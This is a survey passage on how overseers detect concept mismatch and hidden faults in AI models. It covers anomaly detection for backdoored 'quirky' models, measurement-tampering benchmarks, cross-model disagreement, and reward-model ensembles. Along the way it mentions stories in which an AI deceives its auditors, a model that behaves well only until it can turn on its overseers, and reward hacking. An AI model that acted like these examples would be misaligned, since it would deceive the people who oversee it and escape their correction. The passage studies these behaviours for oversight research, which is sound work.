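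A model may have several reasons for the same prediction, and even carefully chosen trusted cases may include a few where the reason is bad. ARC therefore proposed an allowance for bad reasons. Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases the diamond looks safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.9% because the vault stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because someone faked the picture. With an allowance of 1%, any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases could be the complete set of good ones. The first two reasons cover 99.9%, but they don't explain a new case with a faked picture, so the method flags it.

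The same calculation can produce false alarms. If successful defences made up only 0.5% of the trusted cases, the absence of any attempted theft would cover 99.4% by itself. The method would then flag a successful defence as well as a faked picture. ARC acknowledged this problem and suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A safe diamond explains both readings, while a thief has to tamper with each sensor separately. But ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation", and most of the proposal depended on finding one.

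### Objections to the method

In the discussion under the post, Ramana Kumar objected that one explanation could cover both safe and unsafe cases. The explanation describes the model's calculations, which may involve concepts that only resemble human ones. The model's apparent concept of objects persisting over time might be a group of calculations that gives the same results as the human concept on the trusted cases but fails elsewhere. The model would then predict, for its normal reason, that the diamond was there when it was gone.

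With the parcels, this could happen if every dented box among the trusted parcels has broken contents and the model calls these parcels damaged because of the dents. When a dented box arrives with an intact vase inside, the model calls it damaged for the same reason as before. Nothing unusual has happened inside the model, even though the clerk would disagree.

Christiano replied that the method would raise an alarm if it found any explanation that covers the trusted cases but not the new one, so it wouldn't rely on a single explanation. Christiano was willing to assume that the model's concepts were very strange, but doubted that a thief could fool the cameras without changing the reason for the prediction, and asked for a concrete counterexample.

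Kumar then argued that the claim was unfalsifiable, because if every explanation of the trusted cases also covers a theft, Christiano can say that the model didn't "know" about the theft. Christiano answered that researchers could look for cases where a model clearly distinguishes two mechanisms but no explanation separates them, and that they could also test a finished method on planted faults.

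The dispute matters for concept mismatch because the method is meant to find only differences that the model registers. A model that receives information only about the outside of a box doesn't register whether the vase inside is broken. The method could therefore work as Christiano hoped and still miss the mismatch between the model and the clerk.

Christiano also conjectured that whenever a calculation can give the same result by two clearly different mechanisms, there is an efficient way to tell them apart. One example is a test for prime numbers that checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561. A small change to the test catches these exceptions. Christiano knew of no counterexample but had no general argument for the conjecture.

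*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a later essay by a former ARC researcher, is more pessimistic. If both the thief and the AI defending the vault use tiny robots that never appeared in the trusted cases, the diamond may stay safe for a reason that looks highly abnormal. The researcher expected false alarms even from small changes, such as a thief using a different kind of drill, but acknowledged that other ARC researchers expected fewer.

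The essay also questions whether the method would catch a model that behaves well only while doing so helps it gain power, because such a model may turn on its overseers for the same reason it behaved well before. The author was most concerned that nobody at ARC had a working algorithm or a clear idea of what one would look like.

### Tampered measurements

Other researchers tested simpler methods on planted faults. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short computer programs. Each program puts a diamond in a list, then runs the actions of a protector and a robber. Three measurements check the list, one for something as shiny as a diamond, one for something as hard, and one for something whose printed description includes the word "Diamond".

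All three checks pass in both genuine and fake successes, but the diamond is still there only in the genuine ones. In a fake success, one line of code might have left a hard rock in the diamond's place and another might have changed what the list prints. The researchers also built three other datasets, including one of stories in which an AI with a profit target sometimes deceives its auditors.

Only some of the untrusted examples contained tampering, and the detection methods had no labels showing which ones. In the training data for the vault, 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes and 40% were genuine successes. The task was to rank genuine successes above fake ones. On most datasets, the researchers' techniques did better than simple baselines but fell short of the best achievable performance.

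Mallen and colleagues pointed out that this work did not train the correct answers into the models, whereas theirs did for Alice. Later researchers kept the division into trusted and untrusted cases, but some tried to flag answers that the model had produced in an unusual way instead of training a model to recognise the true outcome.

### Detecting Bob's rule

Mallen and colleagues built one of these detectors. It learned what normal internal activity looks like from easy questions for Alice, then had to separate hard questions for Bob from hard questions for Alice. Its score was the Mahalanobis distance:

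distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity on one question, and μ is the average list for the trusted questions. The matrix Σ records how much each number varies on the trusted questions and which numbers vary together. A question scores high if its numbers are far from the average in a direction in which the trusted questions vary little.

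Suppose there are only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But the two numbers normally rise and fall together, so the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for the first point and 8.9 for the second.

The best versions of this detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. But with only two names in the data, a detector could succeed by flagging any question that didn't mention Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for the correct rule and 16 for the faulty one. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the names for the correct rule. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with 12 other names for each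 rule.

With the extra names, detection on the Mistral 7B model improved only on modular addition and was often much worse on the other tasks.

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Online detectors learned only from the trusted set, while offline detectors could also use the test questions, without labels showing which rule applied. The best offline detector used a score called quantum entropy, which combines the Mahalanobis distance with a search for the direction in which the test questions vary most compared with the trusted ones. If many of the test questions follow Bob's rule, this direction may separate them from the rest.

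| Model | Detector | All questions | Alice and Bob give the same answer | Alice and Bob give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Mistral 7B | Mahalanobis (online) | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis (online) | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |

The column for matching answers matters most to an overseer. On these questions, both rules give the same answer, as they do for Cairo, so comparing answers cannot show which rule the model is following. The detectors still did about as well on them as on the other questions. An overseer can therefore use a model's internal activity to detect that it is in a situation where it follows a different rule, even when it gives the expected answer.

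It is less clear that the detectors respond to the rule itself. During training, each model had to learn which names belong with which rule, and a detector might pick up this grouping of names instead. Mistral's results on modular addition suggest this, because the quantum entropy detector separated the two groups perfectly even though the model had not properly learned to answer differently for them.

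The averages also hide large differences between tasks. This table shows the highest score any online detector achieved on each task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.976–1.000 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentence implication | 0.957 | 0.558* |
| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583* |
| Review sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572* |

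\* Llama did not learn to answer differently for the two groups of names.

These figures are optimistic because an overseer wouldn't know in advance which detector would do best. The average online detector scored 0.49 for Mistral on review sentiment, no better than guessing.

On the three marked tasks, Llama showed little or no difference in behaviour to detect, so the low scores there are not really failures. Without those tasks, quantum entropy's average on Llama rises from 0.79 to about 0.90, much closer to its 0.94 on Mistral. The real failures were on city population (0.54 for quantum entropy) and review sentiment (0.79), where Llama had learned Bob's rule. The population task was accidentally flawed, because the correct answer was "yes" for all the trusted questions and "no" for the hard ones. But the task had the same flaw for Mistral, and detectors did well there.

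EleutherAI, which did this research, called the Llama results discouraging. It concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. Detection worked well when the model's average internal activity for Alice was far from its average for Bob, relative to the overall variation. An overseer can't calculate that distance beforehand, because doing so requires knowing which questions trigger the faulty rule. The group decided to lower the priority of this line of work.

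Most of the detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, which limits the benefit of using several. The scores of two pairs of detectors based on internal activity had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors based on estimates of how much each part of the network influenced the answer were more independent. On sentence implication with Mistral, one method for finding outliers scored 0.51 when applied to the activity and 0.96 when applied to these estimates. But simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the average score.

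In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) made many small random changes to a model's internal settings and measured how each change affected the model's confidence in its answers. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanism, the changes should affect the model's confidence in them in similar ways. An answer is suspicious if the model's confidence in it doesn't rise and fall with its confidence in any of the trusted answers.

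This method perfectly separated Alice from Bob on addition, using only questions for Alice as the trusted set. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and earlier detectors had already scored perfectly on addition, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work on review sentiment or city population. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per item on a small language model, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods that read internal activity directly.

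### Concepts missing from the human vocabulary

Bob's rules use concepts that people already have, such as east and north. A model might also rely on a concept that the overseer has no word for. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (*Concept frustration*, 2026) proposed a way to detect when this happens from how the known concepts relate to each other inside the model.

In one thought experiment, someone believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who goes down into the ocean gets closer to both, which makes no sense to someone with no concept of depth.

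To look for such a pattern, the researchers represent each concept as a direction in the model's internal activity. Two concepts have a similarity between −1 and 1, which is positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. A separate method finds further directions without using any human labels. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S1 and S2 be their similarities to one of these unlabelled directions. The three are "frustrated" if:

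sign(Z) ≠ sign(S1 × S2)

For example, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, so Z is negative. But strongly worded text can be either positive or negative, so both concepts may correlate with a third direction, the intensity of the sentiment. S1 × S2 is then positive, which doesn't match the sign of Z. The mismatch is a clue that something outside the human vocabulary affects how the known concepts fit together. It isn't a logical contradiction, since all three relationships can hold at once.

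The similarity measure gives more weight to directions that affect the model's answer. In 50 simulations, frustration by this measure was significantly higher in a round world, where depth changes both distances, than in a flat one (p = 0.005). The difference was not significant with an ordinary geometric measure (p = 0.12).

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. For each task, they trained one model to reach its answer through two named concepts and another to use those two plus a third. For sarcasm, the first two concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the third was intensity. In both tasks, adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two.

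The evidence is weak, with p = 0.0488 in each task. It comes from training on ten overlapping portions of the same data, so the ten results weren't fully independent. The researchers also chose the missing concept themselves, knowing it would produce the pattern they were looking for. The experiment shows that the measure can respond to a known gap in a vocabulary, but not that it can find an unknown one. In the sarcasm task, the "human" concepts came from another AI model's sentiment scores, not from people.

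### How planted mismatches differ from natural ones

Researchers use planted faults largely because they have few alternatives. Keenan and colleagues note that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally in natural settings. Most of their own tests used backdoors, in which a trigger such as a code word sets off behavior that someone trained into the model. ARC recommended backdoors as a clean first test but considered them much more artificial than the difference between a real diamond and a faked picture of one.

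Quirky models are closer to a natural mismatch in that a model could plausibly learn a rule like Bob's from flawed data. Bob's rules often give the same answers as the correct ones, just as dents and breakages often occur together. Mallen and colleagues give the example of a model trained partly on insecure code, which might write secure code in most settings but insecure code when a request resembles the insecure examples.

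A quirky model has learned two rules and switches between them when it sees certain names. It uses the correct rule on the trusted questions, so a detector can compare that processing with the faulty rule's. The delivery company's model, by contrast, applies a single rule to every parcel, including the trusted ones, so a detector that looks for unusual processing would find nothing to flag. The clerk could still find this mismatch by comparing their own verdict with the model's on a dented box that holds an intact vase.

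The planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. EleutherAI pointed out that Bob has a single faulty strategy, so an offline detector can learn from many examples of the same fault. If a model went wrong in a different way each time, collecting examples would help less.

How well the probes work also depends on how researchers plant the fault. Most of the quirky models were made by training that changes relatively few of a model's settings. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the settings, their best type of probe closed 69% of the gap, down from 76%. In a separate test on Mistral, asking the questions in many different styles reduced the average share closed across all types of probe from 63% to 41%.

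Some later experiments plant other kinds of hidden information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity, and called for tests on more complex models of this kind. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to report what the model knows, instead of using an external probe.

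ARC also suggested a test that doesn't require building in a mismatch. An ordinary language model can often produce the same output for different reasons. For instance, when it writes a character's wrong answer to a question in a story, the model may lack the right answer, or it may have the right answer but treat the character as ignorant. Researchers could collect many examples of the first kind and check whether a detector flags examples of the second. They would still need an independent way to tell which reason applied in each story.

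## Using other models in place of the human

Comparing a model with people takes many human judgments. Reznik and colleagues needed 10,080 answers from 60 people to cover 1,008 images. For some tasks, no number of people would be enough. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people couldn't reliably check for safety.

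A second model can judge every case at little cost. An overseer can give the same task to two or more models and look only at the cases where their answers differ. At the delivery company, the clerk may have time to open only 20 of the day's 1,000 parcels. If a second model judges all 1,000, the clerk can open the ones on which the two models disagree.

Whether this exposes the first model's mistaken concept depends on what the second model learned to classify as damaged. If it learned from X-rays of the contents, it will disagree with the first model about the 20 parcels that have only a dent or only broken contents. If it also learned from photographs of boxes, it may treat dents as damage too. If so, the two models will agree about every parcel, and the clerk won't open any. An ensemble only reveals differences between its members, so it can't expose a concept that all of them share and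 people lack.

### Using a second model to check answers

The method works well when the second model doesn't share the first one's mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) looked for confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty can't reveal. In their example, one model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model, given the question and answer, assigns "1942" a low probability.

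They measured this surprise with a quantity called cross-model perplexity:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t), where the sum runs over the T tokens of the answer

A token is a word or part of a word, and p_t is the probability the second model gives to token t, given all the tokens before it. The surprise is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 0.01.

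Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Pairing two models of the same size from different families worked as well as using a large model to check a small one. Of the pairs the paper highlights, the best was OLMo 7B checked by Qwen 7B, which scored 0.90. OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

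On school maths problems, surprise was much less useful, with an AUROC of 0.62. Having the second model solve each problem and comparing the two answers scored 0.90, but this takes more computation. On trivia questions, a more accurate second model helped, because it had to know things that the first one didn't. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B, which was almost equally accurate on trivia, surprise scored only 0.42, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

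In every pair tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the results don't show that a weaker model can check a stronger one. The questions also had accepted answers. High surprise suggests that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or understands a word differently.

### How much two models can miss together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how many mistakes this kind of check misses. Two parties judge a set of false claims. The first accepts a share p1 of them and the second a share p2. A "false agreement" occurs when both accept the same false claim, so nothing alerts the overseer.

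If the parties' errors are independent, both accept a false claim with probability p1p2. If their errors tend to coincide, we have to add the covariance of the errors. Covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and an event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The rate of false agreement is therefore:

FA = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1))√(p2(1 − p2))

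The more accurate party makes errors at the lower of the two rates, min(p1, p2). The other party exposes one of these errors by rejecting the claim, and misses it by accepting the claim too. So the share of the better party's errors that disagreement exposes, called the coverage, is:

C = 1 − FA/min(p1, p2)

Suppose the two parties have error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases (FA), and disagreement exposes 90% of the more accurate party's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, FA rises by 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218 ≈ 0.020, or about 2 percentage points, where 0.30 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the errors. Disagreement then exposes only 51% of those mistakes.

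| Correlation between errors | Both accept a false claim | Better party's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible with these error rates) | 5.0% | 0% |

The error rates are the same in every row, so an overseer can't tell from two models' accuracy alone how useful their disagreements will be. Low correlation doesn't guarantee useful disagreements either. Replacing the model that has a 5% error rate with a completely independent one that has a 30% error rate would give an FA of 3%, which is worse than the 2.5% in the third row. Coverage also doesn't measure false alarms. A second party that rejected every claim would expose all of the first one's errors, but it would also dispute every true claim that the first one accepted.

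Two models that both treat dents as damage have the same error rate and a correlation of 1. Their coverage is zero, even though each gives the same answer as the clerk for 980 of the 1,000 parcels.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of claims. The datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text implies another, and film reviews. This gave them 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. For each model, they compared its text output ("yes" or "no") with a probe of its internal activity.

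They adjusted the threshold for the text outputs so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. Pairs of models then both accepted 13.3% of false claims according to their outputs and 9.1% according to their probes. The formula shows where the improvement came from:

| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent (p1p2) | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
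| Total false agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as the outputs' errors (0.28 against 0.25). The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them, but not the outputs, on labelled claims. Even so, disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the better one's errors.

Pairing models from different families, which differ in training and design, reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but it only reduced false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair's errors than by checking who built the models.

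### Finding shared errors without an answer key

To measure those errors, an overseer needs to know which claims are false, and may have no way to find out. Gorbett and colleagues proposed a partial solution, the "consistency floor", which uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. For example, one pair claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and the overseer can tell this without knowing which one is false. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

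In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim.

| What both models do | Number of pairs | Does the check detect the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the false claim and the true one | 6 | Yes, because the answers contradict each other |
| Accept the false claim and reject the true one | 4 | No, because the answers are consistent |

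False agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. Without knowing any of the answers, the overseer can be certain that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs.

The researchers call the other four errors "shared flips". If the other claim in the pair were the true one, the same responses would be a shared correct answer. So no analysis of the responses alone can detect a shared flip without assumptions about which claims are true. The backwards detectors in the two-switch puzzle were similar, since they were wrong about every switch but never contradicted themselves.

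After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the floor detected 30% to 78% of the false agreements between text outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes, it detected 5% to 77%. This check can detect almost none of the errors made by a model that rarely contradicts itself, however often that model is wrong.

This is a serious limitation when looking for a concept mismatch, because a model that consistently follows the wrong rule produces flips. Suppose two models both treat dents as damage, and the overseer asks them whether each of the 1,000 parcels is damaged and whether it is undamaged. Both will accept the false claim and reject the true one for the 15 parcels with only a dent and the 5 with only broken contents. False agreement is 2%, but the floor is zero. The check is better at finding models that apply a concept inconsistently, as GPT-4o seemed to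 in the potemkin experiment.

The overseer also has to construct the pairs correctly. If nobody has decided whether a scratched lid counts as damage, "damaged" and "undamaged" may both be defensible, so accepting both no longer proves that a model made a mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. With one type of probe, it had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 on other datasets. It worked no better with the internal activity of both models than with that of the better one alone. A simpler method was to check the claims about which either probe was least confident. This method had an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe, and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

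### Panels of models and panels of people

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if its answer differed from the majority's. The experiment therefore directly compares a panel of models with the people it might replace.

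Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

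The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulated panel of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors was right about 94% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors and reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes.

Disagreement within the panel still helped predict its mistakes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, and when at least one dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. An overseer who checked every item with a dissenting vote would have found about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items. The overseer would have missed the other 29 or so mistakes because all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

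Those unanimous mistakes might come from a concept that the models share and people lack. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas Kohli's independence model predicted fewer than one. In about half of these mistakes, the judges answered "contradiction", although this was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. One explanation is that the models count more pairs of sentences as contradictions than most people do.

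Kohli doesn't draw this conclusion, and there are other possible explanations. Some items may be ambiguous, so that the majority label is only the most popular reading. The wording may also have contributed, because Kohli gave the models the technical term "contradiction" instead of "definitely not true", a plainer phrase often used with crowdworkers. An overseer could test this by barring the word "contradiction", as Chalmers suggests, and asking both people and models whether the two sentences could be true at once.

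People's errors were less correlated than the models'. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 5.8 independent votes on the same items, and between 4.0 and 4.8 on two similar datasets. The ten labels were drawn at random from each item's pool of 100, not from fixed panels of ten people. The estimates still suggest that replacing a few people with the same number of models loses a lot of independent information.

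The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They extended error consistency to also account for which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are. They then sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

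Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

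The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. But if the trend has continued, two of today's best models would be worse substitutes for a human check than two weaker models were, after accounting for how often each model is wrong.

### When a strong student departs from its weak teacher

So far, the models have judged cases independently. An overseer can also use one model's judgments to train another, and then look at where the second departs from the first. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up, called weak-to-strong generalisation, to study how people might supervise AI models more capable than themselves. It has three steps:

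1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Train a larger model on the teacher's answers, including its mistakes. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They compared the student with its teacher and with the copy trained on correct labels, and measured how much of the gap between those two the student closed. A student that only imitated its teacher would close none of the gap. When GPT-4 learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, it typically closed about half of the gap on language tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median was only about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's. Students did much worse at predicting which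 chatbot answers people prefer, usually closing only about 10% of the gap.

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is only possible if the student repeated some of the teacher's errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

When a student disagrees with its teacher, how often is the student right? If each question has two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. Let a_S and a_T be the accuracies of the student and the teacher, and g the share of questions on which they agree. Then:

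share of departures in which the student is right = 1/2 + (a_S − a_T)/(2(1 − g))

For example, if the student is 80% accurate, the teacher is 70% accurate and they agree on 80% of questions, the student is right 75% of the time when they disagree. Per 100 questions, it corrects 15 of the teacher's mistakes and gets 5 questions wrong that the teacher got right.

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Their averages allow a rough estimate of how often a student is right when it departs from its teacher. The teachers were right 79.2% of the time and the students 82.5%. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the copy trained on correct labels got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. These made up about 10% of all questions, so the student corrected at least 7.2 of the teacher's mistakes per 100 questions. But it was only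 3.3 percentage points more accurate overall, so it must also have replaced at least 3.9 correct answers with wrong ones. If it corrected no other mistakes, it would be right in 65% of its departures. If it also corrected mistakes that the other copy had made, the figure would be lower, but no lower than about 55%.

In these experiments, a student's disagreement with its teacher was only moderate evidence that the teacher was wrong. On questions where the teacher was right and the copy trained on correct labels was wrong, the student agreed with the teacher only 42.2% of the time. The student tended to rely on what it had learned before, whether or not that was right. Students improved most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from the teacher's before training.

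Some theory supports the hope that a student's departures from its teacher are improvements. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a student can correct its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) links the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher after training. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends that result from predicting numbers to choosing between categories.

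In the simplest case, the student can represent the correct answers exactly and learns the closest version of the teacher's labels that it can represent. The errors then obey a version of Pythagoras' theorem:

teacher's error = student's error + disagreement between them

The teacher's error, the student's error and the disagreement between them are all averages of squared differences. If the teacher's error is 5 and the disagreement is 2, the student's error is 3. The overseer could work out how much the student had improved without knowing any correct answers.

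This fails if the student can't represent the correct answers. In an example from *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), each case has three features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 at random. The teacher labels each case 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. Their answers differ by v in every case, so their disagreement is 1.

| Correct answer | Teacher's error | Student's error |
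|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first row, v is part of the correct answer and the student does worse by leaving it out. In the second, the teacher has the sign of v wrong, so leaving it out helps. The overseer would see the same labels, student and disagreement in both cases, so a student that lacks one of its teacher's concepts can look just like one that has corrected a mistake.

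Recent work has mostly tried to decide which of the teacher's labels to use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that rewarding confidence can leave the student worse than its teacher. On one set of yes-or-no questions with GPT-2 as the teacher, rewarding confidence closed −11% of the gap, while using the weak labels selectively closed 15%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether each of a teacher model's labels was correct, using the teacher's internal activity. They trained the network on one dataset with known answers and applied it to others. On general-knowledge questions, student models trained only on the most trusted labels did about as well as those trained on correct answers in five of eight comparisons, and significantly better in one.

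They also tried keeping only the labels on which two weak teachers agreed. For Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 85.1% with these labels, compared with 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels and 87.1% with the trusted ones. For OLMo2 13B, agreed labels did better than random ones (76.7% compared with 74.7%), but trusted labels reached 80.9%. Agreement between two weak teachers therefore did not reliably identify which labels would help.

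In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the agents' best method closed 97% of the gap, while the best of the existing methods that two of the researchers had tuned by hand closed 23%. The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, which favours methods that suit that dataset. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

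One successful method, which closed 93% of the gap, looked for a direction in the student's internal activity that might represent the truth. If the prediction from this direction disagreed with the teacher's label, the method gave the example very little weight, since at least one of the two had to be wrong. That makes sense for training an accurate student, but an overseer looking for a concept mismatch should keep such examples and have a person review them, because they may be cases where the teacher and the student use a word differently.

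A student model may also depart from a human teacher less often than from the AI teachers in these experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, which would make people's mistakes easier to imitate than those of a small AI model. The student could then learn to simulate its human teacher and agree even when the teacher was wrong.

### Ensembles of reward models

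Developers already use models in place of people in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model predicts which answers people would prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the chatbot may learn to produce it, a problem called reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an answer needs a high score from all or most of them.

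How well this works depends on how much of the error the reward models share. Suppose each model's score differs from the true value by a shared error with a standard deviation of 1, plus an individual error with a standard deviation of 2. The average score of n independent members then has a typical error of:

√(1² + 2²/n)

This is 2.2 for one model, 1.4 for four and 1.1 for sixteen. It never falls below 1, because averaging can't remove the error the models share. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal that error either, since a shared error moves all their scores together. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the same point about ensembles of AI judges, whose disagreement gives information only about the errors specific to each judge.

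*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the reward models in an ensemble have no systematic bias, the harm from their errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so halving the harm takes four times as many models. But developers often fine-tune all the models in an ensemble from the same base model, which can give them the same flawed preferences.

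In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested two ways of making the reward models in an ensemble differ. In some ensembles, the members differed only in the random starting point of the final training on human preferences. In others, they also differed in the random starting point of the much longer, earlier training on text. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and those that also varied the earlier training did best. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because the chatbot still learned to give kinds of answers that every member overrated.

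Shared errors are more dangerous here than when models judge a fixed set of claims, because training searches for answers with high scores. If an answer exploits an error that only one model makes, the others give it a low score, and the overseer can take the disagreement as a warning. But if the models share the error, they all give the answer a high score, so training will tend to favor such answers.

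Only information from outside the ensemble can reveal such an error. If three models estimate a refund at £12, £13 and £15, the differences between their estimates are the same whether the correct amount is £13 or £30. But the overseer may not need many human judgments to detect the error. Li and Cai studied how many correct labels it takes to decide how much to trust each of several weak supervisors. For the kinds of student model they analysed, the number depends mainly on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on how complex the student is. With three supervisors, at most two differences can remain unresolved.

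## Choosing which cases to compare

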